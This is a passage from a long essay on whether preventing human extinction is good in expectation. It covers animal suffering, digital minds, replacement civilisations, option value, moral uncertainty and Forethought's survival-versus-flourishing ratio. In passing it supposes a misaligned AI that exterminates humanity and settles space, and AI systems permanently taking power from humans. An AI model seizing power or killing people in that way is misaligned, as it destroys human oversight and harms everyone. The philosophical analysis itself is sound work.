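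Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it more likely than not that animal farming will shrink substantially or stop, because people will care more about animals and meat substitutes will get cheaper. But the amount of meat eaten per person has risen for more than fifty years, despite falls in a few places such as Germany, where it went from 62.8 kilograms a year in 2011 to 59.2 in 2015. Fish farms kill about 80 billion fish a year. DiGiovanni points out that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large rise in the suffering people cause would have been badly wrong. Attitudes towards animals arguably improved over the same century, so growing concern isn't enough unless it grows faster than our power to do harm.

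Wild animals are a harder case. Most small species produce huge numbers of young, and nearly all of them die soon, often painfully. If those short lives are bad on balance, so are most animal lives, but nobody knows enough about the experience of a fly or a young fish to be confident either way.

The total also depends on how much each animal counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a model that gives a settled cosmos a positive value if each being is weighted by its number of neurons, and a negative value if it is weighted by the square root of that number. A person has very roughly 100 billion neurons and a small insect 100,000, so one person counts as much as a million insects by neuron count, but only as much as a thousand by the square root. Suppose a future has 100,000 insects per person, and human lives are as good, for their weight, as insect lives are bad. The insects' misery would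 then cancel a tenth of human happiness under the first weighting, but be a hundred times as large as human happiness under the second.

At today's ratio of at least a hundred million insects per person, insects would outweigh people on either weighting. The hopeful result therefore depends on the number of people growing much faster than the number of animals. Using other weights, Pilz and colleagues report that animals in total now count for between 15,000 and 5.2 million times as much as humans, so it would take at least 120 trillion people to match them.

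If humanity stays on Earth, its main effect may be on how many wild animals exist. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the average person prevents about 14 million insect-years every year, mostly as a side effect of how we change the environment. This is a large point in favour of human survival if insect lives are bad, and against it if they are good.

Expanding into space could reverse this. Suppose our descendants abolish all wild-animal suffering on Earth, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that they also spread wildlife to a million planets like ours, or simulate an equal amount of it. In expectation, they would create as much wild-animal suffering as they end. DiGiovanni considers these numbers conservative, since our supercluster has around ten trillion stars. He also doesn't expect people to be quick to intervene in nature, because many environmentalists, and even many vegans,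 oppose interfering with it.

Neither side puts much weight on extrapolation. People who tried this a few centuries ago would have left out animals, and perhaps the rest of the universe.

### What will our descendants want?

Our descendants, or whatever else ends up in charge, will have much more powerful tools than we do, so how good the future is depends heavily on how they want to use them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare what these future agents will want for others with what we would want for others after long reflection. The two might largely agree. They might also be unrelated, as with a hypothetical AI that only wants to make paperclips and doesn't care whether people are happy, or opposed, so that future agents seek what we would find terrible.

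Future agents would have goals exactly opposed to ours only by a remarkable coincidence, because very few of the countless possible goals are the reverse of ours. Agreement is much easier to explain, because future agents who care about moral reflection will have more time, knowledge and intelligence for it than we do. So we should expect powerful agents to pursue good things in some futures, things we don't care about in many, and bad things for their own sake in hardly any, which makes the average future look positive.

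Indifference can do enormous harm. Nobody invented factory farming to hurt chickens, and slave owners mostly wanted wealth. Future agents might create digital minds as workers, experimental subjects or entertainment, and ignore how they feel. These powerless beings could vastly outnumber their creators.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that side effects may be small compared with deliberate effects. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, only part of that energy supports conscious experience, and only a fraction of that experience is at its peak. A mind designed purely to be happy could produce far more happiness from the same resources than one designed to do a job.

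Suppose future agents have 10,000 units of resources. They spend 40 on creating happy minds, one on creating minds in agony, and the remaining 9,959 on running workers whose lives are slightly bad, at −1 per unit. If each unit aimed at happiness or agony produces 1,000 times as much as a unit spent on workers, the total is 40,000 − 1,000 − 9,959, or about +29,000. If it produces only 100 times as much, the total is about −6,000. The break-even multiple is roughly 255. These numbers are made up, apart from the ratio of 40 to 1, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz use elsewhere as a wild guess. But they show that the future can be good on balance even if benevolence is rare, provided that deliberate happiness is intense enough.

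DiGiovanni disputes the assumption that happiness and misery are equally easy to produce. Many longtermists think that a really good world requires many different things and is worth far less if one of them is missing. Pain alone is enough to make a world bad. The philosopher Thomas Hurka contrasts a world of only intense, mindless pleasure, which seems not very good, with a world of only intense physical pain, which seems terrible. If good things take ten times as many resources as bad ones, the favourable sum above becomes 4,000 − 1,000 − 9,959, or about −7,000. DiGiovanni concedes that a few ideal futures might still hold enough value to outweigh the rest, and that his argument is weaker for someone who thinks simple pleasures can cancel out simple pains.

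He also doubts that reflection will lead future agents to the values we hope for. The members of a civilisation that has survived and spread will probably like surviving and spreading. They may sincerely want to help others and yet think that more life is always good, even if it contains a lot of suffering. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argues that competition will favour patience over selfishness, because altruists who plan far ahead will gather resources just as selfish agents do. But DiGiovanni observes that a paperclip-maker or a sadist can also be patient. Brian Tomasik writes that "Human(e) values have only a mild degree of control in the present", and would find it surprising if they had much more later.

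Cruelty for its own sake does seem unlikely to shape most of the future, and this is the best part of the argument. One member of the red team came to accept the conclusion for much the same reason. They thought an advanced AI that deliberately produces value would produce astronomical amounts of it, and found it very hard to imagine one that deliberately produces the opposite. But the argument gives no reason to expect most futures to be good, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz say they don't rely on this. They think the rather good futures will contain more value than the rather bad ones contain disvalue, so their optimism depends on what happens in a minority of cases.

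### What do experts expect for digital minds?

Digital minds could outnumber everyone else, so it would help to know whether their lives will be good. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people about this in February and March 2025. The group consisted of 18 researchers who study digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, seven professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and four people who claimed no particular expertise. The survey covered only digital minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

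The median respondent thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle. The median estimate of the chance that someone will have created one was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Many respondents expected very rapid growth after the first one is created. The median forecast was that digital minds would have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people within five years of that point, assuming the first is a machine-learning system created by 2040.

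Caviola and Saad then asked whether the welfare of all digital minds, ten years after the first one, would be positive or negative on balance. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as roughly neutral. Of the 52 people who answered, 20% expected a negative balance. The median was 5 and the mean was 4.4, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

The optimists among them thought that developers might design digital minds to be happy, that happier minds might work or sell better, and that digital minds might be able to edit out their own distress. The pessimists expected people to treat digital minds as tools, give them dull work with no legal protection, or train them in ways that hurt. Both views are plausible, and a mean of 4.4 is barely distinguishable from having no view.

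Some of the other answers matter more for Brauner and Grosse-Holz, whose argument relies on agents creating happy minds on purpose. Respondents disagreed sharply about what share of digital minds people will create intentionally. One large group thought almost none, another thought most, and the median was 37%. The median estimate of how much digital welfare would belong to minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for it was 7.5%, and the most common answer was zero. Respondents seem to expect workers and companions more than minds designed for extreme happiness, at least in the first decade.

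The survey is weak evidence about the long run, since its welfare question covers only the tenth year and our descendants might have billions of years. Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. That could easily make the estimated arrival dates for digital minds too early, but the direction of any bias in the answers about their happiness is less obvious.

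### Who might replace us?

So far the comparison has been between a future with humanity and an empty universe. But if humans die out, some other species on Earth may evolve the intelligence to build a civilisation, or aliens may settle our part of space. Preventing extinction is then worth the value of a human future minus the value of what would replace it:

Value of survival = H − p × N

Here H is the value of a human civilisation that settles space, p is the probability that another civilisation would settle it in our absence, and N is the value of that civilisation. The possibility of replacement is a reason to want us to survive if N is negative, and makes our extinction less of a loss if N is positive.

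Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect a replacement civilisation to be worse than we would be, since our values probably depend in part on human brains and culture. In their derivation, it creates a lower ratio of good to bad than humans would. The table assumes that this ratio is half of ours and that both civilisations create ten units of good and bad in total. It uses 30% for p, which DiGiovanni reports as Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate.

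| What one expects of humans | H | N | Value of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units of good, 6 of bad | −2 | −5 | −0.5 |
| 6 units of good, 4 of bad | +2 | −1.4 | +2.4 |
| 8 units of good, 2 of bad | +6 | +3.3 | +5 |

The pessimist in the top row still thinks survival is bad, but only a quarter as bad as before. If she raised p above 40%, she would want humanity to survive. The moderate optimist now values survival more, because she thinks the likely replacement is worse than nothing. The strong optimist values it slightly less, because a replacement might do reasonably well. Someone who starts out evenly split between optimism and pessimism should therefore move towards preventing extinction.

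The size of this shift is very uncertain. DiGiovanni restates the pessimist's condition as requiring the replacement to be more than 1/p times as bad as we would be. If p is 30%, it has to be over three times as bad. A species that needs millions of years to evolve, or aliens who arrive billions of years from now, would reach less of space than we could, which makes the condition even harder to meet.

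Other civilisations might not be worse than ours. Humans have extended moral concern from the tribe to strangers, and partly to animals, but we have also committed genocide and built factory farms, and we are more prone to planned aggression than most primates. Other civilisations may develop impartial kindness too if reflection and cooperation tend to produce it, but they may not if ours came from accidents of human culture. A civilisation with alien goals might also create less of everything we care about, good and bad, which would bring N closer to zero.

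Other things equal, alien species that want to spread life no matter what will settle more of space than species that first ask whether the lives will be good. So the aliens who would take our place may be worse than the average alien. DiGiovanni finds this plausible, but adds that it might not count in favour of human expansion, because meeting these aliens could lead to conflict and yet more suffering.

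Writing for Forethought, MacAskill and Philip Trammell consider from an optimist's perspective the possibility that another species would replace us. They count a later civilisation on Earth towards S, so a pandemic that kills only humans destroys less value than it seems to. If there is a 60% chance that another species would take over and do as well as us, preventing the pandemic secures only 40% of the value it seems to.

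They put the chance that aliens would settle our corner of space in our absence at about even. Aliens affect F, because Forethought measures the difference that life from Earth makes, and some of what we do with distant galaxies the aliens would have done anyway. Let f be the expected value of our future before we consider aliens, f* the value of the best feasible future, and A the share of our resources that aliens would otherwise use. MacAskill and Trammell assume that the two civilisations split the contested resources evenly, that aliens use them as well as we would on average, and that value rises in proportion to resources. They then get:

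F = (f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2)

If f is 0.1, f* is 1 and A is one half, F falls from 0.1 to about 0.077. (The formula seems to count what the aliens lose to us but not what we lose to them. Counting both would lower F to about 0.07.) Under the original formula, an ordinary future is worth about a quarter less than before, while the gap between it and the best future stays the same. Aliens who are about as good as us therefore make survival less valuable compared with better flourishing. If the aliens would fill their galaxies with misery, the effect reverses, because our survival would keep them from ruining the galaxies we reach first.

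The value of preventing extinction also depends on its cause. A misaligned AI that exterminated humanity would probably settle space itself, without millions of years of delay. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that a future inspired by human values would be better than one created by such an AI on nearly all moral views, so even pessimists about humanity have a reason to prevent this kind of extinction. DiGiovanni, however, tentatively finds it plausible that unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would.

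MacAskill and Trammell give a different reason to place a lower value on survival. A world that needs saving is probably worse than average. Suppose our world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10%. But if someone's work averts a catastrophe, the chance that our world was the badly run one is 95%, and the expected value of F in the saved future is only 1.9%. There may be exceptions. If AI can do a great deal with little computing power, a takeover is more likely, but the futures that avoid one could also be much richer.

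### Relieving suffering that already exists

A person who gives no weight to creating happiness can still hope that our descendants will relieve suffering that already exists. The philosopher David Pearce argues that only humans or their successors could ever end the cruelties of nature on Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz extend the idea to the universe, where there may already be beings we would care about if we knew of them. They offer a rough estimate from the standpoint of someone who cares only about reducing what is bad:

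1. There is a 20% chance that the universe already contains many such beings.
2. If it does, our descendants will devote 25% of their altruistic resources to relieving what is bad in their lives.
3. They will spend 40 times as much on altruistic projects as on malicious ones.

The relief then comes to 20% × 25% × 39/40, or about 5% of these resources, while malicious projects take up 2.5%. Survival therefore prevents about twice as much suffering as it causes. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this an upper bound because our descendants might run out of suffering to relieve.

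DiGiovanni accepts everything but the last ratio, which he thinks should be at most 10 to 1 because people who love life may "help" other beings by multiplying them. At 10 to 1, malice takes up 10% and relief only 4.5%. The break-even ratio is 21 to 1, and it is hard to see how anyone could know whether the true ratio is higher or lower.

More seriously, the estimate counts only the suffering that agents create on purpose, although Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves expect indifference to be a major source of harm. If even a few per cent of resources went to running miserable workers, the margin would disappear. Pilz and colleagues add that we know Earth's animals can suffer but don't know whether life elsewhere can, since it may mostly resemble bacteria or plants. A rescue mission that took wildlife along could easily do more harm than good. The possibility of rescue should make a pessimist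 somewhat less opposed to survival, but it is far too speculative to change her mind by itself.

### What does the verdict depend on?

Members of the red team gave their own odds that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation. One said 85%, another 55% if classical utilitarianism is true, and a third 50%. A fourth gave 95% for reducing extinction risk from AI and 75% for reducing it from other causes. Aaron Bergman gave 30% for pressing a button that lowers extinction risk and changes nothing else, but 75% for the work people actually do, largely because he thinks AI alignment also helps prevent vast suffering. The team had set out to attack the thesis, but mostly ended up leaning slightly towards it.

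Bergman's higher number is more relevant because donors fund actual work. Efforts to prevent a pandemic that kills everyone also prevent pandemics that kill hundreds of millions and leave the survivors poorer, more warlike and perhaps crueller. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that this adds about 50% to this work's long-run value. Rozendal (2019) likewise argues in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* that such work could be good even if the future is worse than extinction. DiGiovanni answers that people who want a more cooperative world should usually work on that directly.

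A positive expected value is also not enough to make survival the top priority. The Sentience Institute points out that prioritizing extinction risk depends on assuming that the expected value of survival is highly positive. On the other hand, some people would protect humanity even if F were zero. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* discusses theorists who think that humanity's existence has value beyond the welfare of the people in it.

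For everyone else, the answer depends first on moral weights. On the strongest suffering-focused views, H is negative however kind our descendants are, and survival can be good only because it prevents something worse or relieves existing pain. A symmetric utilitarian can be more hopeful, but if she gives much weight to insects, the suffering of a modest amount of wildlife spread beyond Earth could outweigh all human enjoyment.

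Evidence about human happiness is the best anyone has, but its usefulness depends on how many non-human minds the future contains. It would be nearly decisive if the future were populated by people like us, but we could infer almost nothing from it about total welfare if there were a thousand digital workers for each person.

Whether the future is good or bad overall may then depend on whose values prevail. People who care about all kinds of minds could create enough happiness to outweigh a lot of neglect, even if they control only a small share of resources. If nobody with power cares, the outcome depends on how those minds happen to feel when nobody has tried to make their lives good. If happiness and suffering count equally, the arguments mildly favour survival. They are too weak to persuade a donor who thinks suffering matters much more than happiness, and much of their force comes from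 futures in which people who care about all minds hold power.

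## Does survival keep the choice open for wiser people later?

A donor who can't tell whether F is positive might leave the question to people who know more. Our descendants will have had longer to think about ethics, and may understand far better what insects and digital minds feel. If they conclude that their future is bad, they can still end it or keep it small, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. On this argument, even a pessimist should favour survival for now because it has option value, meaning that it keeps the choice open until people know more.

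Bostrom made a version of this argument in 2013. Rozendal breaks it into premises, in a part of the thesis that also circulates by itself as *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*. In slightly plainer words, they are:

1. We are deeply uncertain about what is ultimately worth aiming for.
2. If so, there is great option value in preserving humanity's ability to find out what is valuable and steer towards it.
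3. Preventing extinction preserves that ability.
4. So preventing extinction has great option value.

MacAskill wrote in 2014 that if we survive, we "always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct", or, more realistically, of greatly reducing our numbers.

Rozendal accepts that we are uncertain and that extinction is mostly irreversible. (Another species might evolve to replace us, but nobody could choose that after learning that extinction had been a mistake.) But Rozendal objects that an option is worth little to people who can't or won't use it. This is presented as an objection to premise 2, though it seems to fit premise 3 better. The ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it would obviously be worth having, but it is doubtful that we keep it just by surviving.

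### A decision in two stages

Suppose the donor thinks survival has a 40% chance of leading to a good future, worth +10, and a 60% chance of leading to a bad one, worth −10. Extinction is worth 0. If nobody can ever change course, survival is worth 4 − 6 = −2, and she should not fund the engineers.

Now suppose that people in the bad futures find out where they are heading before much harm has happened. With probability *r*, they are both able and willing to stop. Her decision then looks like this:

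- Extinction: 0
- Survival:
  - Good future (40%): +10
  - Bad future (60%):
    - People stop in time (*r*): 0
    - People carry on (1 − *r*): −10

Value of survival = 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × (1 − r) × 10 = −2 + 6r

| Chance that people in a bad future stop | Value of survival |
|---|---|
| 0% | −2 |
| 10% | −1.4 |
| 33% | 0 |
| 40% | +0.4 |
| 100% | +4 |

This pessimist should want humanity to survive if *r* is above one third. Someone who gives suffering so much weight that a bad future scores −100 should want survival only if *r* is above 93%. A strict negative utilitarian thinks even the good futures are worse than nothing, so keeping the choice open gives her no reason to want survival unless she thinks she might be wrong about ethics.

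*r* depends on how likely wise and capable people are to hold power in the bad futures, which is easy to confuse with how likely they are to hold power overall. Imagine a hundred equally likely futures, 40 good and 60 bad, and suppose that such people hold power in 40 of the hundred and stop every bad future in which they do. If those 40 are spread evenly across the good and bad futures, 24 of them are bad, so *r* is 40% and survival is worth having. But if 34 are good and only six are bad, *r* is 10% and survival is worth −1.4, even though wise and capable people are just as likely to hold power overall.

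People might also stop when they shouldn't. Rozendal notes that a small group could drive humanity extinct even when the future looks wonderful. If that happened in one good future in ten, it would subtract 0.4 from the value of survival, reducing it to zero in the case where *r* is 40%. Brauner and Grosse-Holz avoid this complication by counting only altruistic decisions not to settle space. They think people with such motives are very unlikely to hold back when we would want them to go ahead.

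### Who holds power in the bad futures?

People wise enough to notice that their future is bad, and coordinated enough to end it, would probably not have a bad future. Most of the futures that pessimists fear come from people or machines with great power but little wisdom or coordination.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with made-up numbers. They suppose a 50% chance that we would accept a suffering-focused view after ideal reflection, and otherwise a more balanced one. Separately, they suppose the future is equally likely to belong to indifferent agents or to good ones, who want exactly what we would want after reflection.

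| View we would accept | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused | −100 | −10, or 0 if they decide not to settle space |
| Balanced | −5 | +100 |

The option raises the average of the four cases by 2.5, from −3.75 to −1.25, so the future is still bad on balance. It saves the 10 units at risk from good agents but none of the 100 at risk from indifferent ones. If the indifferent agents could also be relied on to stop whenever the future was bad, the average would be +25.

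In a separate model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz gave a 90% chance that the value of the future lies between −0.9 and +0.9, and found an option value of 0.07. If that range describes a bell curve centred on zero, an option that always worked would be worth about 0.22. So the option is worth something, but much less than the simple argument suggests.

How much keeping the choice open is worth depends on why the donor is uncertain. If she trusts our descendants but doesn't know how much suffering should count, she has a lot to gain from letting them work it out. If she is uncertain because our descendants may care only about themselves, she gains nothing by leaving the decision to them.

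But the objection overlooks honest mistakes. A kind civilisation might run billions of digital workers in the false belief that they feel nothing. It would want to know the truth, and would probably stop if it found out. Later people could help even if they didn't share all our values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the example of someone who cares only about X, while future people care equally about X, Y and Z. Those people may know so much more that their decision still produces more X than hers would. The option-value argument is strongest for someone who thinks most bad futures would come from honest mistakes, but few people who worry about vast suffering think that.

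### Can the option run out?

A civilisation may decide to change course when it is too late to do so. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes two ways this could happen. People might start settling space before they have thought hard enough about what they want to do there. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, so if people on Earth later decided that settlement was a mistake, they could hardly coordinate with the settlers to undo it. Alternatively, AI systems might permanently take power from humans, who could still reflect but couldn't act on their conclusions.

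A single ruler could also prevent wiser people from making the choice later. Forethought imagines an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. He might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or he might choose never to learn it because he suspects it would change his aims. In either case, more time and better philosophy would not help.

This objection applies only to option value as a reason for preventing extinction, not to keeping options open in general. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* complained that its title would mislead people about this. Forethought suggests more direct ways to keep options open, such as a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, or treaties on digital rights that lapse unless governments renew them. It also suggests slowing the arrival of human-level AI to give people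 more time to deliberate.

Such measures aim to raise *r*, and the two-stage example shows why this may matter more than raising the chance of survival, S. Suppose *r* is 40% and S is 80%. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.004 to the value of the future, while raising *r* by one point adds 0.048, twelve times as much. This ratio depends on invented numbers, and nobody knows how much a treaty would raise *r*. But a donor who funds the engineers because she wants wiser people to decide should also care whether those people will be able to decide.

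### Would later people choose what she would?

Rozendal imagines a button that would permanently end all sentient life in the universe. You have an hour to decide whether to press it. You don't press it, because you think happiness and suffering take equal amounts of energy to produce and that future agents are more likely to aim for happiness. Thirty years later, when the button is gone, scientists prove that suffering takes far less energy to produce than happiness.

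Survival leaves the button with whoever is in charge later, and they may not want what you want. If you kept it yourself, waiting would be the obvious choice. Another commenter on the same post expects that even thoughtful, human-controlled futures could be terrible. People might accept an enormous risk of suffering for enormous benefits, punish outsiders and heretics severely, or value giving agents free will over preventing harm. The commenter compares this to a paperclip-maker that pauses to reflect on whether the paperclips should be green or blue.

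Stopping would also be hard for people who agreed with the donor, because they would have to give up the wealth that space offers and make sure that nobody launched a ship without permission. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think later people would need to meet a fairly high standard of values, knowledge, unselfishness and coordination all at once, so a little progress on each would not be enough.

Still, extinction is the most one could ask of them. A civilisation unwilling to end itself might agree to stay small, or to stop creating minds that suffer. Those options make a high *r* more likely than the word "extinction" suggests, provided that the people in charge have some concern for suffering.

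### Is reflection still better than acting on today's views?

MacAskill's case for survival is compatible with much of this. He argues that our moral views are probably mistaken in ways we can't see, as our ancestors' were. If we devote all our effort to the aim that seems best today, we may miss something far more important. If we protect survival instead, we may do slightly worse by our current values, but we give humanity a chance to think for a long time and discover what matters.

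Some people conclude that even a small credence in more optimistic moral views (between 1% and 20%) is enough to make preventing extinction the top priority. Suppose a donor is 90% sure that preventing suffering matters most. They reason that if she is right, our descendants will discover this and choose not to colonize space, so she will have lost almost nothing by helping humanity survive, and if she is wrong, she will have helped to secure an enormous good.

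In an essay quoted in the same post, Lukas Gloor replies that under this plan, people would act on suffering-focused ethics only in the futures where it is least needed. If careful altruists end up in control, they will already have avoided most of the bad futures. The danger is that something irreversible happens before compassionate people have a say, and we may be better placed to prevent that now than anyone will be later.

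Gloor gives option value some weight. Long reflection might uncover something that makes inaction look much more dangerous than it does now, and some risk of suffering would still be left to reduce. And if many people come to accept an optimistic moral view after long reflection, the future will probably contain more of what that view values. Gloor thinks these points make preventing extinction quite a bit more important. They can't make it the top priority for someone with only a small credence in optimistic views, but they matter a great deal for someone with a larger credence.

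MacAskill's reply seems a good reason not to rely entirely on today's ethics, but a weaker reason to prefer the engineers to the research institute. Reflective people have usually lost control in a future of vast suffering, so preventing such a future protects the chance to reflect, as preventing extinction does.

### What do most moral views agree on?

Moral uncertainty can also support work on s-risks directly. Nearly everyone agrees that severe suffering is bad, but people disagree much more about what is good and whether creating happy lives does any good. DiGiovanni therefore argues that reducing s-risks may be the best choice under moral uncertainty, even for someone who finds suffering-focused views less convincing than the alternatives.

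Whether that follows depends on how one should act when unsure which moral view is right. One rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Each view gives an act a score for how much there is to be said for it. One multiplies each score by one's credence in the view, and picks the act with the highest total. Another rule is to look for acts that many views approve of. These invented scores show how the rules can differ:

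| | Fund the engineers | Fund the research institute |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric view (60% credence) | +10 | +3 |
| Suffering-focused view (40% credence) | −4 | +5 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | +4.4 | +3.8 |

The first rule favours the engineers, and the second favours the institute because it scores above zero on both views. But if twice as much is at stake on the suffering-focused view, its scores become −8 for the engineers and +10 for the institute. The engineers' total then falls to 2.8 and the institute's rises to 5.8, so both rules favour the institute.

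Nobody knows how to put different moral views on the same scale. Rozendal considers a symmetric view and an asymmetric one that gives a miserable life ten times the weight of a happy life. We could score a miserable life −1 on both views, so that a happy life scores +1 on the symmetric view and +0.1 on the asymmetric one. Or we could score a happy life +1 on both, so that a miserable life scores −1 on the symmetric view and −10 on the asymmetric one. For a donor who finds both views equally likely, it takes about 1.8 happy lives to make up for a miserable one on the first scale and 5.5 on the second. A future with three happy lives for every miserable one is therefore good on the first scale and bad on the second, though her moral beliefs are the same.

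Large populations make this worse, because the stakes grow with the number of lives. Some people feel that we shouldn't settle such vast disagreements by arithmetic, but Rozendal thinks this is just scope neglect. If an act is as bad as 10²³ deaths on one view, and the alternative is as bad as 10²⁴ on an equally credible view, ignoring the difference means ignoring 900 billion trillion deaths. That is a fair reply if the two views share a scale, but nobody has established that they do.

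Sometimes one moral view seems to dominate another whatever scale is used to compare them. In average utilitarianism, the value of a population is its average welfare. In critical-level utilitarianism, it is the sum of how far each person's welfare is above a fixed level, minus any shortfalls. Suppose someone with a welfare of 60 joins a population whose average is 50. The average rises by 1 if there were nine people before, but by only about a billionth if there were ten billion. With a critical level of 20, the gain on the critical-level view is 40 in both cases. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord argued in 2017 that in a large enough world, the critical-level view will therefore outweigh the average view, even for someone who has little confidence in it.

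Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* shows that one can block this result. MacAskill and others have proposed rescaling moral views so that their scores vary equally across the available options, which gives equally credible views equal influence. In a choice between two options, the stakes are then the same on every view, so the donor choosing between the engineers and the institute should follow the view in which she has 60% credence. This prevents high-stakes views from dominating, but it ignores that the choice could be trivial on one view and momentous on the other.

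Expected choiceworthiness does not reliably favour survival either. Mogensen observes that inequality is bad in itself on some plausible theories and neutral on others, but he knows of none on which it is good. Similarly, average utilitarianism aside, the plausible critical levels are zero or positive. A donor who splits her credence equally between critical levels of 0 and 20 should act roughly as if the level were 10. Lives that score 5 then count against survival, even if the people living them are glad to be alive. Averaging over moral views can therefore make the future look worse than it does on the total view alone, although some credence in average utilitarianism might offset this.

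Looking for widely approved acts avoids many of these problems of scale, but it ignores how much good an act does. For example, almost every moral view approves of giving money to a village library, even though it does relatively little good. A sensible version of the rule would also have to consider the size of the benefit, which brings back some of the difficulty of comparing views.

Moral views mostly agree about other things besides suffering. Nearly all of them hold that a pandemic that killed eight billion people would be terrible for those people, whatever they imply about the generations who would never be born. MacAskill warns in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* that philosophers have drawn practical lessons from moral uncertainty too simplistically, and that its implications reach much further than they had noticed. A donor who gives weight to the agreement about suffering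 should also give weight to the agreement about these deaths.

The engineers' work remains more divisive because its largest effect is to make a vast future possible, and moral views differ on whether that is good. In *Discussion Thread*, part of the Effective Altruism Forum's 2025 debate on existential priorities, one participant called improving the future "more robustly positive" than preventing extinction, if it is tractable. Even if reducing suffering is good on every moral view, the donor still needs some reason to think that the institute can do so.

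## If the future is good but far below its best, what is most worth changing?

Suppose the donor concludes that F is above zero. She weighs happiness and suffering about equally, expects a decent future, and is glad that humanity will probably reach it. She no longer worries that the engineers might do harm, but she suspects that the future will be much worse than it could be. She wonders whether to fund work that makes humanity more likely to reach that future or work that makes the future better.

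### How much value is missing?

MacAskill and Trammell built Forethought's S × F formula for someone in her position. They count any future within 0.1 percentage points of zero as a failure to survive, because hardly any future is worth exactly nothing. A misaligned AI that took over, for example, would probably create something of slight value or disvalue. If only futures worth exactly zero counted as failures to survive, nearly all of today's existential-risk work would count as work on F.

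MacAskill works through an example close to his own views, with S at 80% and F at 10%, so the future's expected value is 8% of the best feasible future's. Ending all risk of catastrophe would raise S to 100% and the expected value to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making the future perfect if we survive would raise F to 100% and the expected value to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F to just 12.5% would do as much good as ending all risk of catastrophe, because 80% of 12.5% is 10%.

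The ratio between the two gains is the odds of surviving divided by the "odds" of flourishing:

Ratio = [S / (1 − S)] ÷ [F / (1 − F)]

If S is 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, and if F is 10%, they are 1 to 9. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 36. More value is lost through limited flourishing than through failure to survive whenever F is lower than S.

| S | F | Gain from ending catastrophe | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio | One point of F against one point of S |
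|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 | 8 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 | 19 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 | 99 |

Forethought considers the whole range from the top row to the bottom reasonable, leans towards the higher ratios, and settles on about 100. The range is wide because S and F are both guesses, and the ratio rises sharply as S approaches 100% or F approaches zero.

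The ratio also depends on where one draws the line for catastrophe. In an invented case, there is a 20% chance of extinction, a 40% chance of a drab future worth 0.5%, and a 40% chance of a future worth 19.5%. The drab future is outside the band around zero, so it counts as survival. S is 80%, F is 10%, and the ratio is 36. If the band is widened to one percentage point, the drab future counts as a catastrophe. S then falls to 40%, F rises to 19.5%, and the ratio falls to about 2.8, even though the possible futures and their probabilities are the same. Much of what counts as improving flourishing under the narrow band is preventing nearly worthless futures, which many people who work on existential risk would regard as their own job.

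The top of the scale can move just as easily. If the donor decides that the best feasible future is ten times better than she had thought, F drops from 10% to 1% and the ratio rises from 36 to 396. The ratio rises only because the best feasible future is now further above the default. The default future and every modest improvement to it are worth the same as before.

### From the size of a problem to the next dollar

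The death of the last star will cost more than any pandemic, but nobody should donate to prevent it. What matters to a donor is how much good her next dollar does, and the usual way to estimate that is to multiply three things:

- the value of solving one per cent of the problem (scale)
- the share of the problem that a one per cent increase in resources would solve (tractability)
- the percentage by which a dollar increases the resources (neglectedness)

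This is why Forethought prefers the ratio of 36 to the ratio of 8. One per cent of the gap in F is 0.9 percentage points, while one per cent of the gap in S is 0.2 points, so comparing equal shares of each gap favours F more than comparing equal points does. Neither comparison is wrong, but anyone who compares equal shares has to ask how hard it is to gain 0.9 points of F and how hard it is to gain 0.2 points of S.

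Forethought guesses that flourishing is more neglected than survival, getting between a tenth and a hundredth of the money and labour, adjusted for quality. MacAskill and Trammell call this a "rough guesstimate" and don't support it with a count of people or budgets. They argue instead from what the public would pay for if it understood the stakes. The American government values a statistical life at around $10 million, so cutting the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for some 340 million people is worth about $3.4 trillion (the paper says "over $1 trillion"). Nobody expects America to spend that much on avoiding catastrophe, but most people don't want to die, and some of their willingness to pay should turn into budgets as the dangers become obvious.

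Hardly anyone has a latent desire to see distant galaxies put to their best use, or to slightly improve the future that a misaligned AI would create if it killed us all. Some problems within popular causes are also neglected. For example, many people work against autocracy, but few work on military coups carried out with the help of AI. The paper adds that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, would not want to fund many of these areas, which makes a private donor's money more useful there.

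MacAskill and Trammell admit that weak latent demand for flourishing, which is part of why it is neglected, also makes it hard to improve. A campaigner only has to show people the danger if they already want to survive, but she has to change what they want if they don't care what happens to distant galaxies. MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, and that this roughly cancels its greater neglect.

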